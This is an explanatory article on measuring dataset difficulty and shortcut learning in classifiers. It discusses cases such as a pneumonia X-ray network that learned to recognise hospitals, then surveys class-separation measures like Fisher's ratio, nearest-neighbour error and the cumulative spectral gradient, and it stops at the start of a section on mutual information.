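# Task complexity and overfitting in classifiers: measuring how hard a dataset is

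## Dataset difficulty, features and two kinds of overfitting

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Engineers usually build one with machine learning. They collect examples, label each with its correct category, and run an algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Before training, they set aside some of the examples as a held-out test set and use only the rest, the training set, to train the classifier. Benchmarks report accuracy on the test set, which people tend to treat as a measure of how well the classifier has learned the concept behind the category. Whether it is a good measure depends on the dataset, because some datasets are so easy that a classifier can score almost perfectly after learning little of the concept. Measures of dataset difficulty are meant to identify such datasets before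 anyone relies on the score.

Suppose someone gathers 2,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels, to train a classifier to tell the two apart. Cows mostly live on pasture and camels in deserts, so 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. The person randomly selects 400 photographs for the test set and uses the other 1,600 for training.

### Two ways to overfit

A classifier could store all 1,600 training photographs with their labels and guess on anything else. It would score 100% on the training set and about 50% on the test set. This is ordinary overfitting, which shows up as a gap between the two scores.

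A classifier that ignores the animal and answers "cow" whenever the image contains grass would score 95% on both the training set and the test set, give or take a percentage point from random sampling. The scores match because a random split puts the same regularities in both sets, including the accidental ones. On a new collection where the animals had swapped habitats, it would score 5%. This is dataset overfitting. The classifier has fitted regularities specific to one dataset, so its in-distribution accuracy (on held-out examples from the same source) is high and its out-of-distribution accuracy (on examples from another source, or with different correlations) is low.

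The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. The tagger labeled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, its top five tags included "beach" and "seashore" but not "cow".

Beery and colleagues' main experiment used camera traps, which stay in one place and photograph nearly the same background every time. They trained a network on images taken at ten locations on even days, then tested it on images from odd days at the same locations and on images of the same species at nine new locations. The error rate was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. An ordinary held-out test would have given an error rate of about 19%. The background may not explain the whole gap. Cropping the pictures to a box around the animal lowered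 the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the ratio between them rose slightly. Lighting and camera type also differ between locations, and cropping doesn't remove those differences.

*Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) reports that background bias persists in large vision-language models. It also reports that, in extreme cases, a classifier remains highly accurate after the object is deleted from the picture, as long as the test set has the same biases as the training set.

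Leakage between training and test data can also make a held-out score misleading. In *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images*, a classifier of brain scans made no errors on its internal test set. The researchers had removed identical files, but they had no patient identifiers, so neighbouring slices of one person's scan could end up in both the training and test sets. Such leakage lets a classifier that merely memorises look like one that generalises. Splitting the scans by patient would fix this, but no random split of the cow photographs would stop a classifier from relying on the grass.

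### Intended features and shortcut features

A feature is any property of an input that might predict the label: a word, a packet count, a background colour, or a direction in a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes). The intended feature is the property that defines the concept, here the animal's body. A shortcut feature, such as the grass, predicts the label in the dataset but not reliably elsewhere. Many papers call this a spurious feature.

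*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account. Many decision rules fit the training set, fewer also work on a random held-out test set, and fewer still work on data from other sources. Rules that fit the training set but fail the held-out test use overfitting features, and rules that pass that test but fail on data from other sources use shortcut features.

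"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A classifier can therefore use shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or position to label both the training set and a test set drawn the same way. A fully connected network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects were moved. Nothing in the training images marks shape as the rule people intended, so the training algorithm has no access to that intention.

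Researchers have not settled on a formal definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three existing definitions: a feature that works until the data distribution shifts, a feature whose link to the label isn't causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes can break. They find that under all three, a shortcut is easy to learn and wrong. Their own formal definition treats "shortcut" as a relation between two features. It implies that whenever a core feature exists, any classifier with less than perfect accuracy has some shortcut. This makes it too broad for judging datasets, since nearly all of them would count as having shortcuts.

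Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define a spurious feature more strictly, as one that adds information about the label beyond what the core feature gives during training but not in deployment. This definition also has an odd consequence. If body shape determined the label perfectly, grass would add nothing even during training and would not count as spurious, though a classifier could still rely on it.

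They trained a model to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a mathematical function, given numerical summaries of the function. Both algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the scale changes the summaries but provably not the right answer, which makes the experiment unusually clean. The model explained 85% of the variance in the outcome on the original test functions and 23% on the stretched ones. A model restricted to summaries that stretching cannot alter explained 45% on both. Choosing between the two models by held-out score on the original functions would therefore have selected the worse one for stretched functions.

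### The pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals

The best-documented real case is a neural network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, described by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained it on pooled scans from two hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out scans from those two systems, but 0.815 on scans from a third system, in Indiana.

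Pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai scans (34.2%) than in the NIH scans (1.2%), partly because most Mount Sinai scans came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department. The hospital alone therefore predicts the label fairly well. In the pooled data, about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other scans came from the NIH. If we rank scans only by hospital, with Mount Sinai above the NIH, a random pneumonia scan ranks above a random scan without pneumonia 73% of the time and ties with it another 25% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this ranking on the test set.

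The hospital was also easy to recognise. A second network, trained to identify the source of a scan, was correct on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH scans and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai scans. Metal tokens that technicians place at the edge of the image helped but were hardly necessary, since on average 36 of the 49 patches in an NIH scan were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

Geirhos and colleagues describe the classifier as predicting reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all", which seems too strong. When tested within a single hospital system, where recognizing the system is no help, the same network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its Indiana score of 0.815 is no worse than either, although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. The network had apparently learned something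 about both pneumonia and hospitals, and its pooled test score of 0.931 was misleading because it reflected both.

To test this, the researchers drew five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from each system and the same overall pneumonia rate, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two. With a rate of 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on held-out scans and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on held-out scans and 0.641 in Indiana. The better the hospital predicted the label, the higher the network scored on held-out scans from the training hospitals and the lower it scored in Indiana. Zech and colleagues point out that this is not overfitting in the usual sense, since the network had never seen any of the scans used to compute these scores.

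Such reliance can be hard to spot. *Mask of Truth* covered parts of medical images and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays from the scores alone, but the scores showed no sign of one for glaucoma.

### Predictivity and availability

A training algorithm tends to rely on features like grass and hospitals because they make the label easy to predict. Here, the task complexity of a feature means how hard it is for a given learner to predict the label using that feature. When it is low, the classes are easy to separate. The term has no standard definition, and related terms have different meanings. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, for example, measures how much computation it takes to extract a feature from an image, regardless of how well the feature predicts a label.

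Task complexity has two ingredients, which Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, pull apart. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in a dataset. Availability is how easily a learner can read the feature out of the raw input; work on language models calls it extractability. Their synthetic datasets show how one can move without the other. Each example has a label *y*, either +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers. The predictivity of a hidden number *z* is the probability that its sign matches the label:

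ρ = Pr(*y* = sign(*z*))

To build the input, they multiply each number by a factor α, write it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and add the results. Raising α makes a feature larger in the input without changing ρ. They can also scramble a feature by passing it through layers of a random network, so that the learner has to undo the scrambling before it can use the feature. In a photograph, α corresponds roughly to the number of pixels something covers, and grass usually covers more pixels than the cow.

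Every combination occurs:

| | Predicts the label in this dataset | Does not predict the label in this dataset |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to extract** | Grass behind the animal; the hospital, when one has far more pneumonia | Brightness of the photograph, if cows and camels stand in similar light; the hospital, when both have the same pneumonia rate |
| **Hard to extract** | The animal's body shape, across all poses and angles | Whether the number of visible pebbles is odd or even |

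The hospital appears in both cells of the top row, and recent work suggests the difference between the cells matters in practice. Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer*, trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell NIH scans from Stanford ones. It was right 98.9% of the time. They then added a training penalty that cut this to 85.0%, hoping to make pneumonia predictions more accurate at other hospitals. On a third collection of scans, the average AUC fell from 0.780 to 0.724, and results varied much more between runs. One likely reason is that the pneumonia labels for training all came from the NIH, so the classifier couldn't have learned to use the hospital as a shortcut in the first place.

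Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, also trained on NIH scans alone, and their convolutional network kept most of its ability to rank cases. Its average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on the findings that the NIH data shares with a Stanford test set, and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on those shared with a Hanoi test set, probably because the Hanoi labels were cleaner. But the cut-off scores for declaring a finding did not transfer well. The share of edema (fluid in the lungs) cases the network caught dropped from 42% to under 1% at Stanford, although it still ranked them well. A classifier can therefore fail at a new site without having used a shortcut to rank cases, and a fall in accuracy alone does not show whether the cause is a shortcut or a poorly transferred cut-off.

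A feature's availability depends on the learner as well as on the data. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used the position shortcut in the stars-and-moons pictures, because it applies the same filters everywhere in an image. Measurements of availability can also reflect how well a feature predicts the label. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rose when the researchers strengthened its correlation with the true label, so a high value does not necessarily mean that the feature itself is easy to extract.

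### Complicated boundaries and varied inputs

A dataset can be difficult in at least two senses, and it can be difficult in one but not the other. Classification complexity is how complicated the boundary between the classes is. Input complexity is how varied the inputs are, whatever their labels.

A dataset can have high input complexity and low classification complexity, or the reverse. An example of the first is a page scattered with dots, red to the left of a vertical line and blue to the right. The dots within each class vary widely, but a single straight line separates the classes. An example of the second is a pair of interlocking combs, one red and one blue. Each comb is uniform, but the boundary between them has to wind around every tooth.

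In *How Complex is your classification problem?*, Lorena, Garcia and colleagues (2018) follow earlier work in attributing the difficulty of a classification problem to the shape of the boundary between classes, to classes that cannot be distinguished using the available data, and to having too few examples for the number of dimensions. They count a problem as simpler if even one feature separates the classes well. Classes can still be separable without such a feature. For example, two classes on the surfaces of concentric spheres never overlap, but no single coordinate separates them, so a learner has to combine the coordinates into a distance from the centre.

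A dataset can have varied inputs and still be easy to classify, though people easily mistake variety for difficulty. The pneumonia study used 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems, yet ranking the pooled test scans only by whether they came from NIH or Mount Sinai gave an AUC of 0.861. *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems* proposes using complexity measures to decide whether a dataset is suitable for comparing learning algorithms.

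### The claim to test

Geirhos and colleagues warn about benchmarks whose names suggest a complex ability, such as object recognition, but that can be solved by much simpler means. In terms of features, the claim is that when the easiest predictive feature in a dataset is much simpler than the intended one, high accuracy on that dataset is weak evidence that a classifier has learned the concept.

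If a grass detector would score 95% and a true cow recogniser 97%, a score of 96% is little evidence of which one a classifier has learned. This argument depends only on how predictive each feature is. Complexity becomes relevant if we also assume that training tends to find the simpler feature, which has to be tested by experiment. Hermann and colleagues, for example, found that classifiers can rely on a sufficiently available feature over a more predictive one.

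The claim could fail in several ways. The intended feature may itself be easy to learn, in which case a low complexity score doesn't indicate a problem. A classifier may learn both the shortcut and the concept, as the pneumonia network seems to have done. Or the shortcut may hold wherever people use the classifier. For example, a grass detector works for a dairy farmer as long as the cows stay on grass. If classifiers trained on low-complexity datasets, whether of animals, X-rays or network traffic, transferred as well as any others, a low score would be useless as a warning.

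## Measuring class separation from the data alone

Testing that claim requires measuring how easily a feature separates the classes. The measures that take the least computation use only the labelled data and can be calculated before training the classifier being studied. Most derive from twelve measures that Tin Kam Ho and Mitra Basu published in 2002. These treat each input as a row of numbers, one per feature, and describe how much the classes overlap.

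### One feature at a time

Suppose we measure the greenness of the ground and the flatness of the animal's back in every cow and camel photograph. Within each class, both features follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The class means are 4 units apart on greenness and 1 unit apart on flatness, and half of the photographs show cows.

Fisher's discriminant ratio is the squared distance between the class means, divided by the sum of the class variances:

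*F* = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

The ratio is 16/2 = 8 for greenness and 1/2 = 0.5 for flatness. Changing the unit of measurement doesn't affect the ratio, because it multiplies the top and the bottom by the same amount.

A more direct measure is the accuracy of the best single threshold. To find it, sort the photographs by one feature, try every cut-off, and keep the one that gets the most labels right. Here the best cut-off is halfway between the means. For greenness, that is 2 standard deviations from each mean, and 97.7% of a bell curve lies on the correct side of such a point. For flatness it is half a standard deviation away, which gives 69.1%. With equally common bell curves of equal variance, each measure determines the other:

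accuracy = Φ(√(*F*/2))

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above its mean.

| Feature | Distance between means | Fisher ratio | 1/(1 + ratio) | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenness of the ground | 4 | 8 | 0.11 | 97.7% |
| Flatness of the back | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 69.1% |

If the two features are independent within each class, their best weighted sum separates the class means by √17 ≈ 4.12 standard deviations and has an accuracy of 98.0%. Using the animal as well as the ground therefore raises accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, so training that only reduces errors provides little pressure to use both.

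Ho and Basu's score for a whole dataset, F1, is the largest Fisher ratio among its features. *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems*, Ho's own account of the measures, explains that one good feature is enough to make a problem easy, however useless the others are. F1 for the photographs is 8, and it would still be 8 if flatness had a ratio of 0 or 7. Anyone looking for shortcuts should therefore keep each feature's ratio. They also have to decide which feature is the intended one, because the calculation doesn't take that into account.

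Papers calculate F1 in different ways. In Ho's account, a high value means an easy dataset. In their survey, Lorena and colleagues instead use 1/(1 + ratio), which lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for harder datasets. They also give other formulas for the ratio. The one they adopt uses each class's distance from the overall mean instead of the distance between the classes, and gives 4 for greenness. Another counts every pair of classes twice and gives 16. After the inversion, the same photographs score 0.11, 0.20 or 0.06 depending on the formula, so F1 values from two papers are comparable only if both use the same one.

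### Scores based on ranges

F2 and F3 use only the lowest and highest value of each feature in each class. To calculate F2, the overlap volume, we divide the length of the overlap between the two classes' ranges by the total range for each feature, then multiply the results. If greenness runs from 0 to 6 for camels and from 4 to 10 for cows, the ranges share 2 of the 10 units, which gives 0.2. If the only other feature, flatness, gives 0.6, F2 is 0.12.

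Because F2 multiplies the overlaps of individual features, it shrinks as features are added. Thirty features with an overlap of 0.6 each give an F2 of about 0.0000002, which looks like near-perfect separation. *Spectral Metric for Dataset Complexity Assessment* (Branchaud-Charron, Achkar and Jodoin, 2019) reports an F2 of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for photographs of ten makes of car, each compressed into a shorter list of numbers, yet a standard image network mislabelled about 70% of the test photographs.

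F3, the feature efficiency, was originally the share of examples outside the overlap between classes on the best single feature. Lorena and colleagues also reversed this measure and use the share inside the overlap. In their example, 14 of 30 points fall in the overlap on one feature and 25 of 30 on the other. F3 is the lower share, 14/30, or 0.47.

Both scores depend heavily on outliers. One cow on a dried-out field, or one camel with the wrong label, can extend one class's range across most of the other's. The scores also depend on sample size. With ten photographs per class, the ranges of greenness in the worked example usually don't overlap at all, so F3 is 0. With 1,000 per class, the most extreme photographs typically lie about 3.2 standard deviations from their class mean, and roughly a fifth of all the photographs fall in the overlap, so F3 is about 0.2. The classes themselves haven't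 changed, and the best threshold still gets only 2.3% of the labels wrong.

Threshold accuracy has a different weakness. It can make a useful feature look worthless when one class is much larger than the other. In the pneumonia data, most scans showed no pneumonia even at Mount Sinai, so the most accurate rule based on the hospital is to answer "no pneumonia" for every scan. Averaging the accuracy over the two classes fixes this. The rule "Mount Sinai means pneumonia" then scores about 86%, which matches the AUC from ranking scans by hospital. With the NIH coded as 0 and Mount Sinai as 1, the hospital's Fisher ratio is about 2.1, well above the ratio for the flatness of the back in the worked example.

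### Many features together

Some classes separate only when a classifier combines features. In principle, the complexity of the boundary between two classes is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces the labels. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so Ho and Basu used simpler geometric descriptions. Later work relies especially on three of them.

- **Nearest-neighbour error (N3).** Give each example the label of the example closest to it, and count the share of wrong answers. N3 is high when the classes mix locally. A winding boundary does not raise it much, as long as the examples are dense enough.
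- **Share of borderline points (N1).** Ignore the labels and connect all the examples into one network without loops, using the smallest total length of line (a minimum spanning tree). N1 is the share of examples with a direct line to an example of another class. It rises with a longer boundary, with overlap between the classes and with wrong labels.
- **Error of a linear classifier (L2).** Fit the best flat boundary to the data and count the share of examples on the wrong side. L2 is high when no flat boundary separates the classes.

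Each of these measures reflects more than one property of the data. Lorena and colleagues note that N1 can be high even when a straight line separates the classes, if the gap between them is narrower than the usual distance between neighbours within a class. N1 can also be low for a complicated boundary if each class forms compact clumps. L2 is zero whether the classes barely separate or lie far apart. N1 and N3 also depend on the distances between examples, so multiplying one column by 100 can change both, but leaves every Fisher ratio unchanged.

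The measures differ most clearly on simple shapes. The table gives their values for very large samples of four two-class datasets. The rings dataset has two concentric circles of radius 1 and 2, one per class. Exclusive-or has four tight, equal clusters at the corners of a square, and diagonally opposite corners share a label, so an example's class depends on whether its two features match (both high or both low) or differ.

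| Dataset | F1, inverted (1 is hardest) | Best single threshold | Lowest error of any straight line | Nearest-neighbour error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curves, means 4 apart | 0.11 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| Concentric rings | 1 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Random labels | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

F1 doesn't distinguish the rings and exclusive-or from random labels, though only the random labels are impossible to learn. In the rings and exclusive-or, both classes have the same mean on each feature, so every Fisher ratio is zero. A threshold does a little better on the rings, because any point more than 1 unit to the right of the centre must belong to the outer ring. The nearest-neighbour error separates the learnable datasets (3.4% or less) from the random labels (50%) most clearly.

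Averaging such scores can hide which classifiers will find a dataset hard. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) reports the mean of L2, N1 and N3 for several small synthetic datasets. On a noisy exclusive-or problem with 120 training examples, the mean made the problem look fairly easy, although a linear classifier got 20% wrong and the nearest-neighbour rule under 1%. In the main experiment, a language model wrote out the weights of small networks directly, without any training. Its linear network scored 75.8% on new exclusive-or examples, and its network with a hidden layer scored 100%. Garrido Merchán concludes that the linear error predicts when a hidden layer is worth having, which the mean fails to do. One spiral-shaped dataset was an exception. It had the highest linear error, but adding a hidden layer lowered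 the score, apparently because the language model got the spiral's inner turns wrong.

### When there are too few examples

Any dataset looks easy to separate if it has enough features. A linear classifier with *d* features can fit every possible labelling of *d* + 1 points if the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). It can still fit half of all labellings of 2(*d* + 1) points. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 features, so a linear classifier could separate about 3,000 such images even if each label came from a coin toss.

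One of the datasets Branchaud-Charron and colleagues used has 498 photographs, labelled by whether they show a hot dog. A linear classifier could fit those labels, or any others, from the raw pixels. The image network they trained on this dataset still mislabelled 38% of the test photographs.

In Ho's experiments, 452 of 844 two-class problems drawn from 14 public datasets were linearly separable. Some of those problems may well be simple, but some would have been separable under any labels, because the training sets ranged from 2 to 4,648 examples and had between 8 and 480 features. For this reason, Ho calls a value computed from a fixed sample "apparent complexity". A sparse sample can also make a simple problem look complicated, for example when a few scattered points make a straight boundary appear to bend.

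Single-feature scores have the same problem, since the best of many useless columns can score well by chance. With six photographs per class and 10,000 columns of pure noise, about 22 columns would separate the classes perfectly. One check is to choose the feature and threshold on half of the data and measure accuracy on the other half. Another is to shuffle the labels and recompute the score. If it barely changes, the score reflects the size of the table more than the classes.

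### The cumulative spectral gradient

All of these measures are harder to apply to image datasets. A single pixel means little, and the distance between two images' pixels is a poor guide to whether they show the same thing. The measures can also be slow to compute. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, Branchaud-Charron and colleagues needed 72 seconds to compute F1 and about ten hours to compute the nearest-neighbour error, which requires comparing every pair of images.

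Their alternative, the cumulative spectral gradient (CSG), compares classes instead of individual images. The calculation has five steps.

1. **Embed the images.** A network called an autoencoder learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers from which it can rebuild the image. An algorithm called t-SNE then places these lists on a two-dimensional map, with similar images close together. Neither step uses the labels.

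2. **Estimate the overlap between classes.** Draw *M* images from class *i*, and estimate how densely the images of class *j* lie around each one, using the distance to its *k* nearest neighbours in class *j*. The average of these densities is the overlap *S*ᵢⱼ. The researchers settled on *M* = 100 and *k* = 3.

3. **Build a similarity graph.** Each class becomes a node, and its overlaps with all the classes form its profile. The weight of the link between two classes depends on how similar their profiles are:

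   *w*ᵢⱼ = 1 − Σₖ|*S*ᵢₖ − *S*ⱼₖ| / Σₖ|*S*ᵢₖ + *S*ⱼₖ|

   (In this formula, *k* runs over the classes.) The weight is 0 for classes that don't overlap and 1 for classes with identical distributions.

4. **Compute the eigenvalues.** Put the weights in a matrix *W* and each node's total weight on the diagonal of a matrix *D*. The matrix *L* = *D* − *W*, the graph's Laplacian, has one eigenvalue per class, the smallest of which is always 0. The others reflect how much weight someone would have to cut to split the graph into separate groups, so they stay near 0 when the classes hardly overlap.

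5. **Add up the gaps.** Sort the *K* eigenvalues from λ₀ upwards and divide each gap, λᵢ₊₁ − λᵢ, by *K* − *i*. Replace each result with the largest one so far, and add them all up.

With two classes, the eigenvalues are 0 and 2*w*, and the score is *w*, the weight of the only link. With three classes, if cats and dogs have a link of 0.6 and lorries have no link to either, the eigenvalues are 0, 0 and 1.2, and the score is 0.6. If all three classes have links of 0.6, the eigenvalues are 0, 1.8 and 1.8, and the score is 1.2. The last step therefore gives a higher score when confusion spreads across all the classes than when it is confined to one pair.

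The score reaches its maximum of *K* − 1 when all *K* classes are identical, so a score of 1 means complete overlap for two classes but fairly little for ten. Branchaud-Charron and colleagues leave comparing datasets with different numbers of classes to future work. "Spectral" here refers to the eigenvalues of the graph of classes. The later spectral measure for network traffic describes how varied the inputs are and ignores the labels.

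### How well the spectral gradient predicts accuracy

The study used 11 datasets and three convolutional networks, but its main result comes from the six datasets with ten classes each. Across these, CSG's correlation with test error was 0.968 for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and 0.935 and 0.951 for the two newer networks. The best older measure, nearest-neighbour error, had a correlation of 0.773 with AlexNet's error. In a separate experiment, the researchers swapped images between the classes of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. As they mixed more classes, CSG rose from 0.12 to 5.51 while AlexNet's error rose from 1% to 91%.

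The correlation of 0.968 comes from only six datasets, and the usual approximation puts its 95% confidence interval at about 0.73 to almost 1. The six also fall into two groups. CompCars (the car photographs) and STL-10 have scores near 3 and errors of about 70%, while the other four have scores below 1.2 and errors below 20%. Among those four, the correlation with AlexNet's error is 0.71. On four two-class datasets, CSG had a correlation of 0.995 with AlexNet's error, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour error was almost as high, at 0.976.

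The two hard datasets are also the two with the fewest training images, about 500 per class. When the researchers cut CIFAR-10 down to 500 images per class, its CSG score rose from 1.10 to 2.59 and AlexNet's error rose from 18% to 42%. CSG therefore partly reflects the amount of data, and the researchers suggest using it to decide how many images to collect. On a large set of traffic images, the score stayed nearly flat until they had removed about 80% of the data, and AlexNet's error followed the same pattern. Computing the scores took under five minutes, compared with five days to train the networks.

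Li, Togo and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Complexity Assessment Based on Cumulative Maximum Scaled Area Under Laplacian Spectrum*, repeated the comparison on the same six datasets and found correlations of 0.900, 0.943 and 0.911. Their variant of the score, which also uses the area under the curve of eigenvalues, reached 0.969, 0.961 and 0.950. The embedding seems to matter at least as much as the formula. Without t-SNE, the correlation between CSG and AlexNet's error fell to 0.690, lower than the 0.776 for the nearest-neighbour error on the same embedding. These scores come only partly "from the data alone", since a person has to choose an embedding and often train it. Usable information, covered in the next section, makes the dependence on a particular learner explicit.

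Gul, Naim and Bhat (2025) were more critical of the score in *Evaluating Cumulative Spectral Gradient as a Complexity Measure*. They applied it to knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as "Paris, capital of, France". The task is to predict the last item, and each possible answer is a class. The score rose steadily with the number of neighbours *k*, and they described its correlation with performance as "near-zero".

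However, the average correlation they report is −0.644. Their performance measure is higher for better models, so a working complexity score should correlate negatively with it. They also used a different formula, the largest eigenvalue minus the smallest, without the scaling or the running maximum. The study is therefore weak evidence against the original score's predictions. Their finding about *k* need not contradict the original study either. Branchaud-Charron and colleagues found that the correlation hardly changed for *k* between 1 and 11, which can be true even if every dataset's score rises with *k*. The dependence on *k* does make a score hard to interpret when its *k* isn't reported.

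### Software and recent uses

Three free packages compute the older measures: DCoL in C++, ECoL in R and problexity in Python. ECoL accompanies the survey by Lorena and colleagues and contains 22 measures in six groups, which cover single features, linearity, neighbourhoods, graph structure, dimensionality and class imbalance. Komorniczak and Ksieniewicz (2022) reimplemented all 22 in *problexity*. Given a table of features and a list of labels, it returns every value and their average.

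Their example is a well-known breast cancer dataset, with 569 tumour samples and 30 measurements of cell nuclei. F1 is 0.227 on the inverted scale. The linear classifier's error is 0.070 and the nearest-neighbour error is 0.084, which suggests the dataset is easy. F3 is 0.478 because almost half of the samples fall in the overlap between classes on even the best feature. F2 rounds to zero, as expected for a product over 30 features. The average of all 22 measures is 0.203, but it has no obvious meaning because it gives class imbalance and the number of columns the same weight as the overlap between classes.

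The same package can also give different results for the same data. Four of the measures involve random numbers, and Komorniczak and Ksieniewicz print two sets of results for this dataset, with a linearity measure, L1, of 0.225 in one and 0.433 in the other. Definitions also vary between packages. As Komorniczak and Ksieniewicz describe it, problexity's N1 counts the lines that connect different classes, whereas the survey's N1 counts the points at the ends of those lines, which can be twice as many.

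Mohammad (2025), in *How Ensemble Learning Balances Accuracy and Overfitting*, gives a Fisher ratio of 12.3 for this breast cancer dataset. Undoing the inversion in problexity's 0.227 gives 3.4, so the inversion alone does not explain the difference. Mohammad used such scores to explain when it is worth using an ensemble, a model that combines many simpler ones, usually decision trees. A second score, linearity, is the accuracy of a linear classifier divided by that of a similar classifier with a curved boundary. On the breast cancer data it was 0.97, and ensembles did no better than a linear model, which was 97% accurate. On a heart disease dataset it was 0.82, and tree ensembles were 5 to 7 percentage points more accurate than linear models.

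The overfitting in Mohammad's title is ordinary overfitting within one dataset, so the study does not test whether such scores reveal shortcuts.

*A Multi-Criteria Complexity Evaluation of Cyberattack Detection Datasets in Industrial Control Systems* combines twelve of the measures to rank benchmark datasets from the easiest to separate to the hardest. Such a ranking can help researchers avoid testing a new attack detector only on easy data. It doesn't show whether the easy datasets are easy because attacks on industrial equipment are obvious or because of how the data was recorded.

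Researchers also use the measures as inputs to models that predict which classifier will do best on a new dataset, as in *Meta-Learning for Classifier Selection in Image Datasets* (2026). In the largest recent test of this idea, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) ran seven interpretable classification methods on 79 two-class tables of real data. It described each table by its size, its class balance, F1, the nearest-neighbour error and a few similar measures. These descriptions did not reliably predict how well the methods would do or which would do best. Similar measures worked well for regression, where the target is a number instead of a class. So the high correlations on six image datasets don't seem to carry over to tables in general, even for accuracy on data from the same source.

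### Agreement with test accuracy

Even a score that predicted test accuracy perfectly might not predict dataset overfitting. The studies of CSG and its variant compared scores with accuracy on held-out data from the same source. Pascual-Triana, Charte and colleagues (2020) did the same in *Revisiting Data Complexity Metrics Based on Morphology for Overlap and Imbalance*. They counted how many balls it takes to cover a dataset when each ball may contain only one class, and judged their measures by their correlation with the performance of standard classifiers. This is a sensible check on a measure of in-distribution difficulty, but a shortcut raises in-distribution accuracy as effectively as the intended feature does.

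No score of this kind can tell the two apart, because every measure in this section depends only on the numbers and the labels. If we swap the column headings in the worked example's table of greenness and flatness, the animal's back becomes the easy feature and the ground the hard one, but every measure keeps the same value. Yet a classifier trained on the original table would fail on cows at the beach, while one trained on the swapped table would probably do fine, because the columns mean different things and behave differently in other data.

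A low complexity score can therefore go with either good or bad transfer. In the pneumonia cohorts of Zech and colleagues, dividing the cases unevenly between the hospitals raised the AUC on held-out scans from those hospitals but lowered it on scans from Indiana. A score that followed held-out performance would have rated the uneven cohort as the easiest, and anyone who took that as a sign of clean data would have picked the worst training set. Treating the low score as a warning would have been right in this case, but it would be a false alarm for a dataset whose intended feature is easy to learn.

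In *Investigating the Impact of Balancing, Filtering, and Complexity on Predictive Multiplicity*, Cavus and Biecek (2024) used 21 datasets to study whether complexity measures indicate how often equally accurate models disagree. Such disagreement looks like a more promising signal, but models that use different features can still agree on nearly all of the test data. If a grass detector is right on 95% of the photographs and a true cow recogniser on 97%, they can disagree on at most 8%, even though they would give opposite answers for almost every cow on sand.

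A proper test would compute the scores for many datasets, train a classifier on each, and check whether lower scores went with larger drops in accuracy on data from other sources. Billa and colleagues tested their models under a shift, but they changed only the proportion of each class in the test set, by up to a factor of two. A classifier that uses grass to tell cows from camels, and is 95% accurate on both, would stay 95% accurate whatever the proportions, so revealing its reliance on grass would take a different kind of shift.

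## Measuring difficulty with a trained model

Mutual information is a standard measure in information theory of how much an input reveals about a label. It is defined using entropy, the average number of bits it takes to state a label. Mutual information is the label's entropy minus the entropy that remains for someone who knows the input. With equal numbers of cow and camel photographs, the label has an entropy of 1 bit. If every photograph leaves no doubt about the animal, no entropy remains, so the mutual information is also 1 bit.

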